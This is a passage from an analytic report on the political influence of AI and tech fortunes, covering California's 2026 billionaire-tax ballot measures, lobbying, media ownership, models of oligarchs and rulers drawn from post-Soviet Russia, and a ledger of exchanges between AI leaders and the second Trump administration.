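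The most pessimistic estimate came from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that Hoover expected the tax to raise only $30 billion, partly because owners of nearly 30 percent of the taxable wealth had already left. Hoover estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion once departing billionaires stopped paying income tax, which implies about $69 billion in lost income tax. But a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, estimated that all of California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year. At that rate, the state would lose $69 billion only if all of them left for more than twenty years. Hoover's net loss is therefore plausible only if billionaires pay far more income tax than that paper estimates, or if many other taxpayers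 follow them out. The Legislative Analyst's cautious middle estimate seems the best of the three.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin started moving out of California before the cutoff, and their fortunes alone could account for most of the wealth that Hoover counted as gone. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta that he would stay in California for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances, and in return Meta agreed to give him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. He evidently valued his power over Meta more than the money he could have saved by moving, which fits Cohen's account of founders better than Winters's.

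Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax raised roughly ten times as much as supporters, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Their main committee, Building a Better California, raised over $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. The measure's supporters put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, so he would have owed almost $15 billion if the state had still counted him as a resident. In that case, reducing the chance of the tax by one percentage point would have been worth almost $150 million to him, more than a $100 million donation. Few people who would have benefited from the health spending had nearly as much to gain individually, and there were only about 200 billionaires to organise.

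The committee also backed two rival measures so that the tax, Proposition 40, might fail even if a majority voted for it. Courts could have blocked it if either rival had received more votes. According to the California Secretary of State's summary, Proposition 41 would ban new state taxes whose revenue is exempt from a spending limit that voters approved in 1979. Proposition 40 had such an exemption. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. According to the petition summary in Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Taxes on Retirement Holdings and Personal Savings Amendment (2026)*, it also bans most taxes based on a person's actions or circumstances before the tax took effect.

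Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9 percent to 47.1 percent, according to the 9 November count. Four days later, the Associated Press projected that Proposition 42 would pass. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) puts the measure's lead at 2.6 percentage points with about 96 percent of votes counted. The totals may still change slightly before the 11 December deadline for certified figures listed in the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

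Proposition 42 could matter for longer than the defeat of the tax. The backers of Proposition 40 have promised to try again in 2028, but voters would now have to amend the state constitution again before California could tax wealth. Proposition 42's ban on retroactive taxes also targets the residence date, which made Proposition 40 hard to escape. In effect, the founders' spending has given them time to leave before any future tax of this kind begins.

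### Why the money worked in California

One explanation for the different results is that the rich were defending their wealth together in California, whereas AI companies were opposing each other and faced hostile voters. Division wasted money in New York, where most of the $21.3 million only offset the other side's spending. Voters were hostile too, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night, according to Stan.

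Unity may help donors avoid waste, but it does not explain who won. The crypto industry was united in Ohio, spent $64 million on one side, and lost. In California, the billionaires were not quite unanimous. Jensen Huang, who lives there, had said in January that the tax on billionaires didn't bother him. Many Californians also disliked billionaires enough to vote for taxing them.

Party labels help explain when political spending changes votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. The effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide.

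| Contest | Who spent | Could voters follow party labels? | Did the larger spender win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | Mostly billionaires, against | No | Yes |
| New York's 12th District primary | AI networks on opposite sides | No | No |
| Ohio Senate | Crypto, for the Republican | Yes | No |
| South Carolina Senate | AI, for the Republican | Yes | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Crypto, for the Republican | Partly, since the opponent was independent | Yes |

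The comparison is rough because it counts only these donors' money in the Senate races, not the parties' own spending. Still, crypto groups backed winners with $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries, a much better record than in the general election. It was also a very bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress amid anger over data centres, and most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. A few million dollars was unlikely to save them. The data-centre votes show, though, that voters who already have a firm opinion don't need a party label to guide them.

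California's tax might also have failed without the billionaires' money. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, as did both candidates to succeed him, the state's largest teachers' union, its medical association and the Planned Parenthood affiliates, so unsure Democrats could find plenty of people they trusted on the "no" side. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places the result in a long history of Californians rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. They have passed only about a third of citizens' initiatives since 1912. Undecided voters tend to vote "no", which keeps the law as it is. An October poll had the tax ahead by 45 percent to 43 percent with 12 percent undecided, so about four-fifths of the undecided would have had to vote against it to produce the result.

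In 2022, Newsom opposed Proposition 30, which would have raised income tax on people making over $2 million. Its supporters, led by the ride-hailing company Lyft, outspent its opponents, but it still lost by about 15 points. A governor's opposition can therefore be enough to defeat a tax on the rich even when most of the money is on the other side. Proposition 40, by comparison, lost by less than six points despite a tenfold spending disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money alone defeated it. But the outcome would have reversed if about 315,000 people had changed their minds, and $333 million of campaigning may well have moved that many.

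Proposition 42 is better evidence of what the money achieved. Political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them, and the billionaires were trying to pass this one. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires supplied $159 million for it. Firefighters' and police unions promoted it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, and Newsom endorsed it. Voters who thought they were protecting their own savings also added a protection for billionaires to the constitution. Without the billionaires, probably no one would have put such a measure on the ballot.

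The same voters made permanent an existing income tax on people who earn more than $360,000 a year. *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026) reported nearly 59 percent in favour in an early count. The tax was easier to defend because it already existed, but the combination of results is what Winters would predict, because an income tax falls more heavily on surgeons and lawyers than on founders. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper estimates that billionaires' state income tax is about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year.

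### Lobbying

AI companies spend much less on lobbying than on elections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $11 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Mother Jones, though this was more than ten times what they spent in 2023. Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than the three largest American oil and gas companies combined, and only the pharmaceutical industry outspends the big technology companies as a group.

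Lobbying can be very profitable when the public isn't watching. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies that lobbied for a tax break on foreign profits saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. They chose a campaign that had succeeded, so the average return must be much lower. Donations can also help people get meetings with officials. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings and told some offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials met with the visitors three to four times as often when their offices had been told this.

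The advantage shrinks when other rich groups lobby against the change. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between money and success. Well-funded groups usually faced other well-funded groups, and most of the time policy didn't change. Leading the Future can therefore hope to block new federal restrictions, but the national rulebook it wants would be harder to win, because Congress would have to act despite opposition from Anthropic and from states that want to keep their own laws.

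### Media ownership

Several people with AI fortunes also control large media companies. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, renamed it X, and later merged it into xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Larry Ellison's family controls CBS and has tried to take over CNN, and Oracle, his software company, owns 15 percent of TikTok's American business. Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, bought *The Washington Post* for $250 million in 2013. These purchases are flexible in Markus and Charnysh's sense, because an owner can change a media company's politics without giving it up.

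Media can change votes, but the size of the effect depends on what else people can watch. Before Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV, owned by the oligarch Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places that could receive NTV with similar places that couldn't, and found that access to it cut the government party's vote by about nine percentage points. In the United States, where viewers had more choice, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote in 2000 by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Even half a point can decide a close election, but an American owner is unlikely to match Gusinsky's influence with one channel.

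The best evidence on X comes from a 2023 experiment in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but they did not change their party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative accounts it had led them to. The experiment does not show that Musk designed the feed to make users more conservative, but he could change it for every user at once, which no newspaper owner can do with an article.

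There is little evidence about CBS so far beyond critics' impressions. Krugman accuses the Ellisons of turning the network into a right-wing mouthpiece, but he doesn't measure how its coverage has changed or whether its viewers have changed their minds.

Bezos stopped *The Washington Post*'s editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris days before the 2024 election. This probably had little direct effect on the vote. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in 2011 that newspaper endorsements persuade readers mainly when they are surprising, and a *Post* endorsement of a Democrat would not have been. But around 250,000 people reportedly cancelled their subscriptions within days. Bezos can afford the lost revenue, but an owner has less influence through a newspaper when fewer people read it.

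## When the rich control rulers, and when rulers control the rich

Campaign money can defeat a tax, but it is less useful against a government willing to arrest business owners or seize their companies. Much of the evidence on both situations comes from Russia and its neighbours, because some of the same businessmen there bought favours from one government and obeyed the next. Economists have also modelled when each outcome is likely.

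### Buying laws after communism

State capture means that private actors shape laws and rules to their own advantage. A factory owner who pays legislators to ban a rival's imports is capturing the state. Paying an inspector to ignore a blocked fire exit is a different kind of bribery, because it only changes how an official applies an existing rule.

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), used a 1999 survey of more than 3,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. Managers rated how much their business was affected when others bought parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, court rulings or favours from the central bank, or gave illegal money to political parties. A country's score was the share of firms that reported a significant effect, averaged across these practices. Azerbaijan scored 41 percent, Russia and Ukraine 32, and Hungary and Slovenia 7.

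The survey also asked whether "firms like yours" paid officials to influence new laws, a wording that let managers admit it indirectly. Hellman and colleagues called firms whose managers said yes "captor firms". These firms had more secure property and grew faster than other firms, but only where capture was common. Ordinary bribery brought no clear benefit anywhere. Captor firms were often newcomers, partly buying protection that a better state would have given everyone. They were competing with large old companies that had inherited their influence and didn't need to pay for it.

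The growth figures may overstate what capture achieved, because firms that were already growing had more money for bribes. A low score is also ambiguous. Uzbekistan scored 6 percent and Belarus 8 percent, about the same as Hungary, presumably because their presidents held so much power that firms could buy little influence.

Hellman and colleagues count only private payments to officials as capture, so their measure would miss most of what AI companies do in politics. Dávid-Barrett, who builds on their work, also treats capture as a type of corruption. A donation to a super PAC or a ballot-measure committee is legal, so it would not count even if it changed the law in the same way as a bribe. For AI, it makes more sense to ask who gains from a rule and whether the rule would exist without their money. Proposition 42 probably counts as capture by that test, although it required no bribery.

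Industrial oligarchs also drew political influence from their workers in a way that AI founders can't. Karnowski and Szufel describe how Ukrainian factory owners could sway elections through the many workers who depended on them for a living. Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees are too few to decide an election, and they could easily find other jobs.

### Why oligarchs may want a weak ruler

Firms that capture the state often gain at one another's expense, so oligarchs as a group would benefit from a ruler who stopped this. In *Dictators and oligarchs*, Guriev and Sonin (2009) explain why oligarchs may not want such a ruler.

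Their model has two oligarchs, who each choose in every period whether to run their business or to raid the other's, for example by bribing judges. Suppose each makes $10 billion if neither raids and $6 billion if both do. If only one raids, he makes $14 billion and the victim makes $2 billion. Raiding pays better whatever the other does, so both raid and end up with $6 billion. A ruler could stop this by protecting property at a cost of $2 billion, which would leave everyone $6 billion better off in total.

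A weak ruler can't stop the raiding, because either oligarch can remove him without the other's help and then raid. Removing a strong ruler takes both oligarchs, so he can protect property. But he needs only one oligarch's support to stay in office, so he can take everything from the other. No ruler can credibly promise both to restrain the oligarchs and to leave their property alone.

The oligarchs' choice of ruler depends partly on how well they can bargain with him. If changing rulers costs nothing, Guriev and Sonin's condition for choosing a strong ruler simplifies to *G* > *r*(1 − *b*)/*b*. Here *G* is the total gain from protecting property, *r* is what each oligarch makes when both raid, and *b* is the oligarchs' share of the bargaining power. In the example *G* and *r* are both $6 billion, so the oligarchs want a strong ruler only if they have more than half the bargaining power.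 Otherwise they prefer to keep raiding each other.

They also can't remove a strong ruler once they have chosen him, because if one oligarch moves against him, the other does better by taking a bribe to support him. Oligarchs in an unpredictable economy therefore tend to choose a weak ruler, whom they can always replace later. An outside threat that reduces everyone's income by the same amount makes them more likely to choose a strong ruler, because they have less to lose from him. By this logic, AI founders who fear China more than their own president might accept a president with more power over them.

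With more than two oligarchs, the danger depends on how many must act together to remove the ruler. If it takes five, he can rob four, because those four cannot remove him without a fifth.

Guriev and Sonin assume that oligarchs choose the ruler, that no court can bind him, and that he doesn't care about his reputation. Their model describes the United States poorly as a whole, because voters choose the president and judges do rule against him. But its account of divide and rule requires only that each owner can gain by deserting the others, and the owners of AI companies that compete for the same customers and contracts fit this description well.

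### When owners shut out newcomers

Owners who control the government can also use it against people who aren't rich yet. Acemoglu (2008), in *Oligarchic Versus Democratic Societies*, compares a country where business owners make policy with one where everybody votes. In the democracy, workers are the majority. They tax firms as heavily as they can without driving owners to hide their income, but they let anyone start a firm, because more firms mean higher wages. In the oligarchy, owners abolish taxes on themselves and make starting a firm so expensive that nobody competes with them for workers.

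The oligarchy can be richer at first. Suppose the economy would produce 100 if its ablest people ran every firm and paid no tax. The oligarchy starts at 100, while taxes reduce the democracy's output to 80. But over time, some owners lose their talent for business and other people gain it, and in the oligarchy the original owners keep their firms. If a fifth of people are good at running firms, and the rest produce half as much, the oligarchy's output eventually falls to 60. If able owners have a 10 percent chance of losing their ability in each period, and the others have a 2.5 percent chance of gaining it, the democracy overtakes the oligarchy in the sixth period.

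New technology widens the democracy's advantage, because the people who are good at using it are often not the existing owners. Acemoglu's main historical example is the Caribbean sugar colonies, which were among the richest places in the world in the 18th century. Their planters had secure property and no interest in letting newcomers build up industry, and the colonies fell behind the northeastern United States. In a more recent example, Bob Rijkers, Caroline Freund and Antonio Nucifora found that 220 firms connected to the family of Tunisia's President Ben Ali produced about 3 percent of private output but earned 21 percent of private profits, and clustered in industries where the government restricted entry.

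Acemoglu assumes that owners have to run their own firms. If they could cheaply hire better managers, blocking newcomers would not reduce output. Page and Brin stopped running Alphabet years ago, so the loss from protecting AI founders might be smaller than the model implies. But hired managers would not fully replace competition, because they answer to the same owners.

His model is a good reason to look closely at any AI rule that existing companies can afford to follow and new ones can't. A licence for training frontier models might be such a rule. Anthropic has called for stronger safeguards, and it deserves the same scrutiny as companies that oppose them. But an entry barrier doesn't prove capture, because the same licence could protect the public from a dangerous model while also protecting Anthropic from a competitor.

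### Russia's reversal

In the mid-1990s, Boris Yeltsin's government borrowed from banks against its shares in large oil and metals companies and never meant to repay the loans. The banker who ran each auction usually awarded the shares to himself at slightly above a very low minimum price. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, point out that most of the biggest owners in 2003 had become rich in other ways. They traced who controlled about 1,700 large firms and found that 22 business groups accounted for roughly 40 percent of sales and employment.

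These owners had lobbyists throughout the government and could block policies they disliked. But Tompson (2004), in *Putin and the ‘Oligarchs’*, thinks the word "oligarch" exaggerates their independence, because officials had helped them make their fortunes and could still ruin them. They were also bad at working together except when they faced an immediate common threat, as in 1996, when they united to get Yeltsin re-elected.

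In the months after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, investigators put pressure on Russia's leading businessmen one after another, and Putin then rescued most of them. For example, federal prosecutors settled a case against Vladimir Potanin's nickel company soon after Potanin met Putin. The businessmen learned that they were vulnerable and that the president could protect them.

On 28 July Putin met 21 of the oligarchs and promised not to redistribute their property. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* quotes him telling business leaders that month that they had largely formed the state themselves, so they should not "blame the mirror". The owners left believing they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics.

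Nobody wrote this bargain down, and Tompson argues that neither side could make a promise the other would believe. Putin's promises became harder to believe as he grew stronger, because others could do less if he broke them. Tompson admits he first expected the bargain to last.

Two media owners were left out of it. Vladimir Gusinsky had opposed Putin in the last elections. Boris Berezovsky had helped Putin win, which made Putin look indebted to an unpopular man. Both owners lost major assets and went into exile. The others made one half-hearted attempt to help Gusinsky and then abandoned both men, much as Guriev and Sonin's model would predict.

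Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, kept funding opposition parties and discussed selling a large stake to an American oil company. Police arrested him in October 2003. The government demanded billions in back taxes and auctioned the main part of Yukos, which soon passed to the state oil company Rosneft. In 2005 a court sentenced Khodorkovsky to nine years in prison. Guriev (2020), in *Khodorkovsky Marks the Spot*, considers this the turning point for Russian institutions under Putin.

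Yukos's parent company was in Gibraltar, but this didn't save the business, because the oil was in Siberia. Arbitrators in The Hague awarded Yukos's former owners $50 billion in 2014, and Russia refused to pay.

Yukos was the best known of many coercive takeovers, according to Yorke's thesis on such takeovers. Olcott notes in *Vladimir Putin and the Politics of Oil* that the arrest of Yukos's head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, did not mean prison for every leading oligarch. Most of them complied and stayed rich. Roman Abramovich sold his oil company to state-controlled Gazprom for $13 billion in 2005. Two years later, Oleg Deripaska, who controlled most of Russia's aluminium, said he would give up his company if the state asked for it.

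Rising oil prices also made Putin less dependent on the owners' goodwill. If he had needed their investment to avoid a recession, he might have treated them more carefully, as he did in 2000.

### Comply, leave or resist

An example with invented figures helps to explain why most of the Russian owners gave in. Suppose an owner has $20 billion and the government demands a fifth of it. An owner who complies keeps $16 billion but still faces a 5 percent chance that the government seizes everything it can reach. One who leaves in time can take 30 percent of the fortune, or $6 billion. One who stays and resists alone faces a 60 percent chance of seizure. After a seizure, the owner recovers only $3 billion, half of what leaving in time would have saved, because the government freezes accounts and warns foreign banks.

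Complying is worth 0.95 × $16 billion + 0.05 × $3 billion, or about $15.4 billion. Resisting is worth 0.4 × $20 billion + 0.6 × $3 billion, or $9.8 billion, so the owner complies.

If the owner can leave with 90 percent of the fortune, leaving becomes the best choice, and it remains so for any share above about 78 percent. If instead the fortune is hard to move, but all the leading owners resist together and so cut the chance of seizure to 10 percent, resisting is best.

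| Situation | Comply | Leave | Resist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent can leave, owner resists alone | $15.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $9.8 billion | Comply |
| 90 percent can leave, owner resists alone | $15.7 billion | $18.0 billion | $13.4 billion | Leave |
| 30 percent can leave, owners resist together | $15.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $18.3 billion | Resist |

The alliance in the last row is fragile. If the government offers to excuse one owner from the demand, that owner can expect 0.95 × $20 billion + 0.05 × $3 billion, or about $19.2 billion, by accepting, compared with $18.3 billion by staying in the alliance. Once enough owners have accepted such offers, the rest are back in the position shown in the first row.

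Courts can replace an alliance. If an owner can move 30 percent of the fortune, resisting is the best choice whenever the chance of seizure is below about 27 percent. A reliable court can bring the chance below that level even for an owner with no allies, and the government can't end a court case by buying off the owner's competitors.

The owner in the first row would also comply with a very untrustworthy ruler, because complying beats resisting until the chance of seizure after compliance reaches about 48 percent. Russian owners may therefore have been sensible to accept Putin's bargain even if they doubted that he would keep it. The example leaves out the risk of prison, which makes resistance even less attractive, and it assumes that owners care only about money. A founder who thinks a government's demand would make AI dangerous might resist at much worse odds.

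### Conditions to check for AI

The models and the Russian case suggest six conditions that decide whether owners or rulers have the upper hand:

| Condition | Helps owners when | Helps the ruler when | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity among owners | Competitors defend a company under attack | Competitors stay silent or take its business | Joint lawsuits, and who wins the contracts that a punished company loses |
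| Independent courts | Owners can win quickly and officials obey | Judges defer, or rule too late to matter | Rulings against the government, and what officials do next |
| Ruler's time horizon | The ruler will need secure property after leaving office | The ruler wants money or obedience now and doesn't fear a successor | Term limits, the ruler's own assets, and how past rulers fared |
| Control of force | Police and prosecutors can refuse improper orders | They answer to one person | Dismissals and resignations of prosecutors |
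| Movable assets | The company can work from another country | Its chips, sites and customers are within reach | Computing capacity abroad, and who licenses it |
| Replaceability | The business fails without its owner | Others can run it or supply the same thing | Staff departures and lost customers after a founder leaves |

A ruler's time horizon is the hardest condition to interpret. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay takes less at once, because a healthy company will keep paying him. If a company pays $2 billion a year in tax and would bring in $8 billion if seized, a ruler with ten years left would collect more by taxing it, while one with three years left would collect more by seizing it. But Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites’ Rotation and Asset Ownership*, argue that the prospect of losing office can make rulers protect property if they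 own some themselves, since they will need the same protection later. A president with a family business who is about to leave office might therefore seize other people's companies or protect them, depending on whether he expects his successors to follow his example.

Whether owners can move their assets affects state capture as well as discipline. Owners who can't leave, like most American AI founders, have more reason to seek control of the state.

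Early evidence suggests that the people who hold frontier AI fortunes are divided, which favours rulers. Leaders of frontier companies and their investors funded opposing sides in the 2026 midterms, even though the small number of companies should make it easier for them to cooperate.

Whether a founder can be replaced is a separate question from whether the company can. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman, so removing a founder can badly damage the company. But the leading models are close enough in ability that a government can often buy from a competitor. A president who wanted to punish an AI company might therefore do better to cancel its contracts than to force out its founder.

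### Capture and discipline together

A government can give in to rich owners on some matters while keeping them under control. After 2000 Deripaska owned Russia's second-largest carmaker, and the car industry lobbied harder than ever for protection. The government had made it a priority to join the World Trade Organization, and membership would have required lower tariffs on cars, but the industry won higher tariffs on used imports. Guriev and Rachinsky put the benefit at $2,000 to $4,000 a car, when Russian cars sold for $4,000 to $8,000. In the same years, Gusinsky and Berezovsky lost much of their property and Khodorkovsky went to prison. Deripaska got the policy he wanted but still depended on Putin to keep his companies.

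Favours can even make owners easier to discipline, because a ruler who gives an owner a tariff or a contract can later threaten to take it back. Guriev and Sonin cite research on 19th-century Mexico, where presidents protected the property of chosen owners in return for political support. Punishing one owner can also be a favour to another, who can then buy the punished owner's assets or take over their customers.

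Sometimes nobody can tell who is in charge. Ismail (2025) describes how South Africans began to use the term "state capture" in 2016 for the relationship between President Jacob Zuma and the Gupta brothers, a family of business tycoons. The allegation was that Zuma was beholden to the family. But such an arrangement can serve both sides, and while it does, the same facts are consistent with either side controlling the other.

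It is clearer who has control when owners and rulers disagree. The ruler has control if an owner loses the company after opposing the ruler, and the owners have control if they can force the ruler to abandon an attempt to tax or regulate them. An AI company that gets the federal rules it lobbied for has gained influence over policy, but if it stops criticising the president for fear of losing its government contracts, the president also has power over the company.

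## Bargains between AI leaders and the second Trump administration

Since January 2025, the leaders of American AI companies have given President Donald Trump donations, investment pledges, public praise and a share of some of their revenue. His administration has given them export licences, contracts and very light regulation. Some of this was an exchange and some would have happened anyway, but it is hard to tell which is which. Economists studying other governments have faced the same problem. Their best method is to look at how a company's share price moves when its ally in power suddenly looks stronger or weaker.

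### What a political connection is worth

The classic study, *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), examines Suharto's Indonesia. The economist Raymond Fisman used a Jakarta consultancy's ratings of the country's 25 largest business groups, from one for the least dependent on political ties to five for the most. Groups owned by Suharto's children scored five. Fisman followed 79 listed companies from the 25 groups through six episodes between 1995 and 1997, when rumours about Suharto's health reached the stock exchange.

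The more dependent companies did worse in all six. In July 1996, for example, returns were 0.95 percentage points lower for each extra point on the scale, so the best-connected companies returned almost four percentage points less than the least connected.

The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so these losses understate what the connection was worth. Fisman estimated that for every 1 percent the market fell on such news, each step up the scale added about 0.28 percentage points to a company's loss. When he asked investment bankers in Jakarta what Suharto's sudden death would do, they most often said the market would fall 20 percent. At that rate, the best-connected companies would have lost about 23 points more than the least connected. Fisman admits that this extrapolates far beyond his data, but even half that figure would be large.

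Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, searched 47 countries for companies whose top officers or large shareholders held political office or were close to someone who did. She found 541 such companies among about 20,000 listed ones, and those 541 made up nearly 8 percent of total stock market value. A company's value rose by about 2 percent on average when an officer or large shareholder entered politics, but showed no clear gain when a politician joined the board.

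Politically connected companies do not necessarily perform well. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) found that governments were more likely to rescue connected companies than similar ones without connections, and that among the rescued companies, the connected ones performed worse. *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms* (Faccio, 2010) found that connected companies had larger market shares but weaker accounting results than unconnected ones. One explanation is that companies that struggle to compete have the most reason to look for a political patron.

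The American evidence is mixed. Fisman and several co-authors later found that ties to Vice-President Dick Cheney were worth about nothing to investors. But Daron Acemoglu and co-authors found that when news broke in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would run the Treasury, shares in financial companies with ties to him rose about 6 percent within a day. Geithner was about to decide which banks to rescue in the financial crisis. Connections seem to raise a company's value in the United States when one official has wide discretion over that company, and export licences for AI chips involve that kind of discretion.

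### The ledger since January 2025

In this section, an exchange counts as documented if its public terms, or a statement by one of the parties, link what the two sides gave. It is plausible if an official could have been returning a favour but nothing public shows it. It is a coincidence if the benefit has a better explanation, such as an earlier promise or the fact that companies also received it without giving anything.

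| Date | AI leaders or their partners gave | They received | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 million each for the inauguration from Altman, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Repeal of President Biden's order on AI safety | Coincidence |
| January 2025 | The Stargate pledge of $500 billion for data centres | A White House launch and promises of help with electricity | Plausible |
| January 2025 | A 2024 fundraiser that the investor David Sacks hosted | Sacks's post as White House AI and crypto adviser | Plausible |
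| January–September 2025 | Settlements with Trump of $25 million from Meta, about $10 million from X and $24.5 million from Google's YouTube | An end to his lawsuits over his suspended accounts | Documented |
| May 2025 | Gulf investment pledges | Access to advanced American chips, and new customers for Nvidia and OpenAI | Documented |
| May 2025 | An Emirati fund's use of the Trump family's cryptocurrency | The same chip access | Plausible |
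| July 2025 | Pledges to build in the United States | Faster permits for data centres | Coincidence |
| July 2025 | Various gifts from some winners, none from others | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Coincidence |
| August 2025 | 15 percent of revenue from certain chip sales to China | Export licences for Nvidia and its rival AMD | Documented |
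| August 2025 | About 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel | Federal grants, and an end to Trump's attacks on its chief executive | Documented |
| September 2025 | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman to Trump's super PAC | A December order against state AI laws | Plausible |
| October 2025 | Donations for a White House ballroom from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Goodwill, but no specific favour | Plausible |
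| January 2026 | A 25 percent tariff on chips bound for China | Case-by-case licences for a better Nvidia chip | Documented |
| September 2026 | Signatures on a voluntary safety accord, and praise for Trump | No binding federal safety rules | Plausible |
| November 2026 | Huang's long public support for Trump | Trump's call for Nvidia to reinstate him | Plausible |

Two of the coincidences have explanations other than payoffs. In July 2024, months before the inauguration donations, the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump's order on permits continued a policy that both parties supported, since Biden had ordered agencies to help build data centres on federal land. The Pentagon contracts are also a poor example of bought favour, because one went to Anthropic, whose chief executive had opposed Trump in 2024 and which later had a severe dispute with the Pentagon.

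The investment pledges are worth less than their headline figures. Builders were already working on Stargate's first site in Texas when Trump announced the project, a partnership of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then caught him apologising that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Meta probably would have built most of the data centres covered by the pledge under any president, so the pledge added little to its costs and gave Trump something to announce.

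Intel paid more. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and by 22 August the government was taking a stake in the company in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already awarded to Intel. Trump later said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. The government also bought shares in mining companies in 2025, but it announced no stake that year in a company that trains frontier models.

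Sacks advised on AI policy while keeping his role at his investment firm under ethics waivers, and he denied any conflict of interest. *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that the White House cancelled the signing of an AI security order in May 2026 after Sacks, who no longer held the AI policy post, warned the president about voluntary testing of new models. Trump signed an order about ten days later. If the report is right, Sacks delayed the policy but could not stop it.

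### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration brokered several computing deals during the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Under a preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. OpenAI and Oracle joined a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's new AI company, Humain, ordered Nvidia chips. In return, the Emiratis promised to invest in American data centres. The trade of chips for investment is documented, because the administration tied export licences to that investment.

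The Trump family also did business with the same people. In May 2025 its cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. A company that issues digital dollars keeps the interest on the real dollars behind them, so $2 billion at 4 percent would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that, four days before the inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

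World Liberty and the White House deny any connection between World Liberty's business and the chip deals, and no public document shows one. There was also a reasonable case for the deals, since the Gulf states had money and electricity and might otherwise have bought Chinese technology. But any official who negotiated with Tahnoon about chips was dealing with a business partner of the president's family. American AI companies gained from the deals whether or not the family's business helped bring them about.

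### Overriding state laws

The industry's biggest request was a single set of national rules in place of state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year ban on most such laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order helped the companies but didn't give them the single set of rules they had asked for.

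Their position has since shifted. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The national rules the industry wanted could be stricter than many of the state laws.

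### A quarter of Nvidia's sales to China

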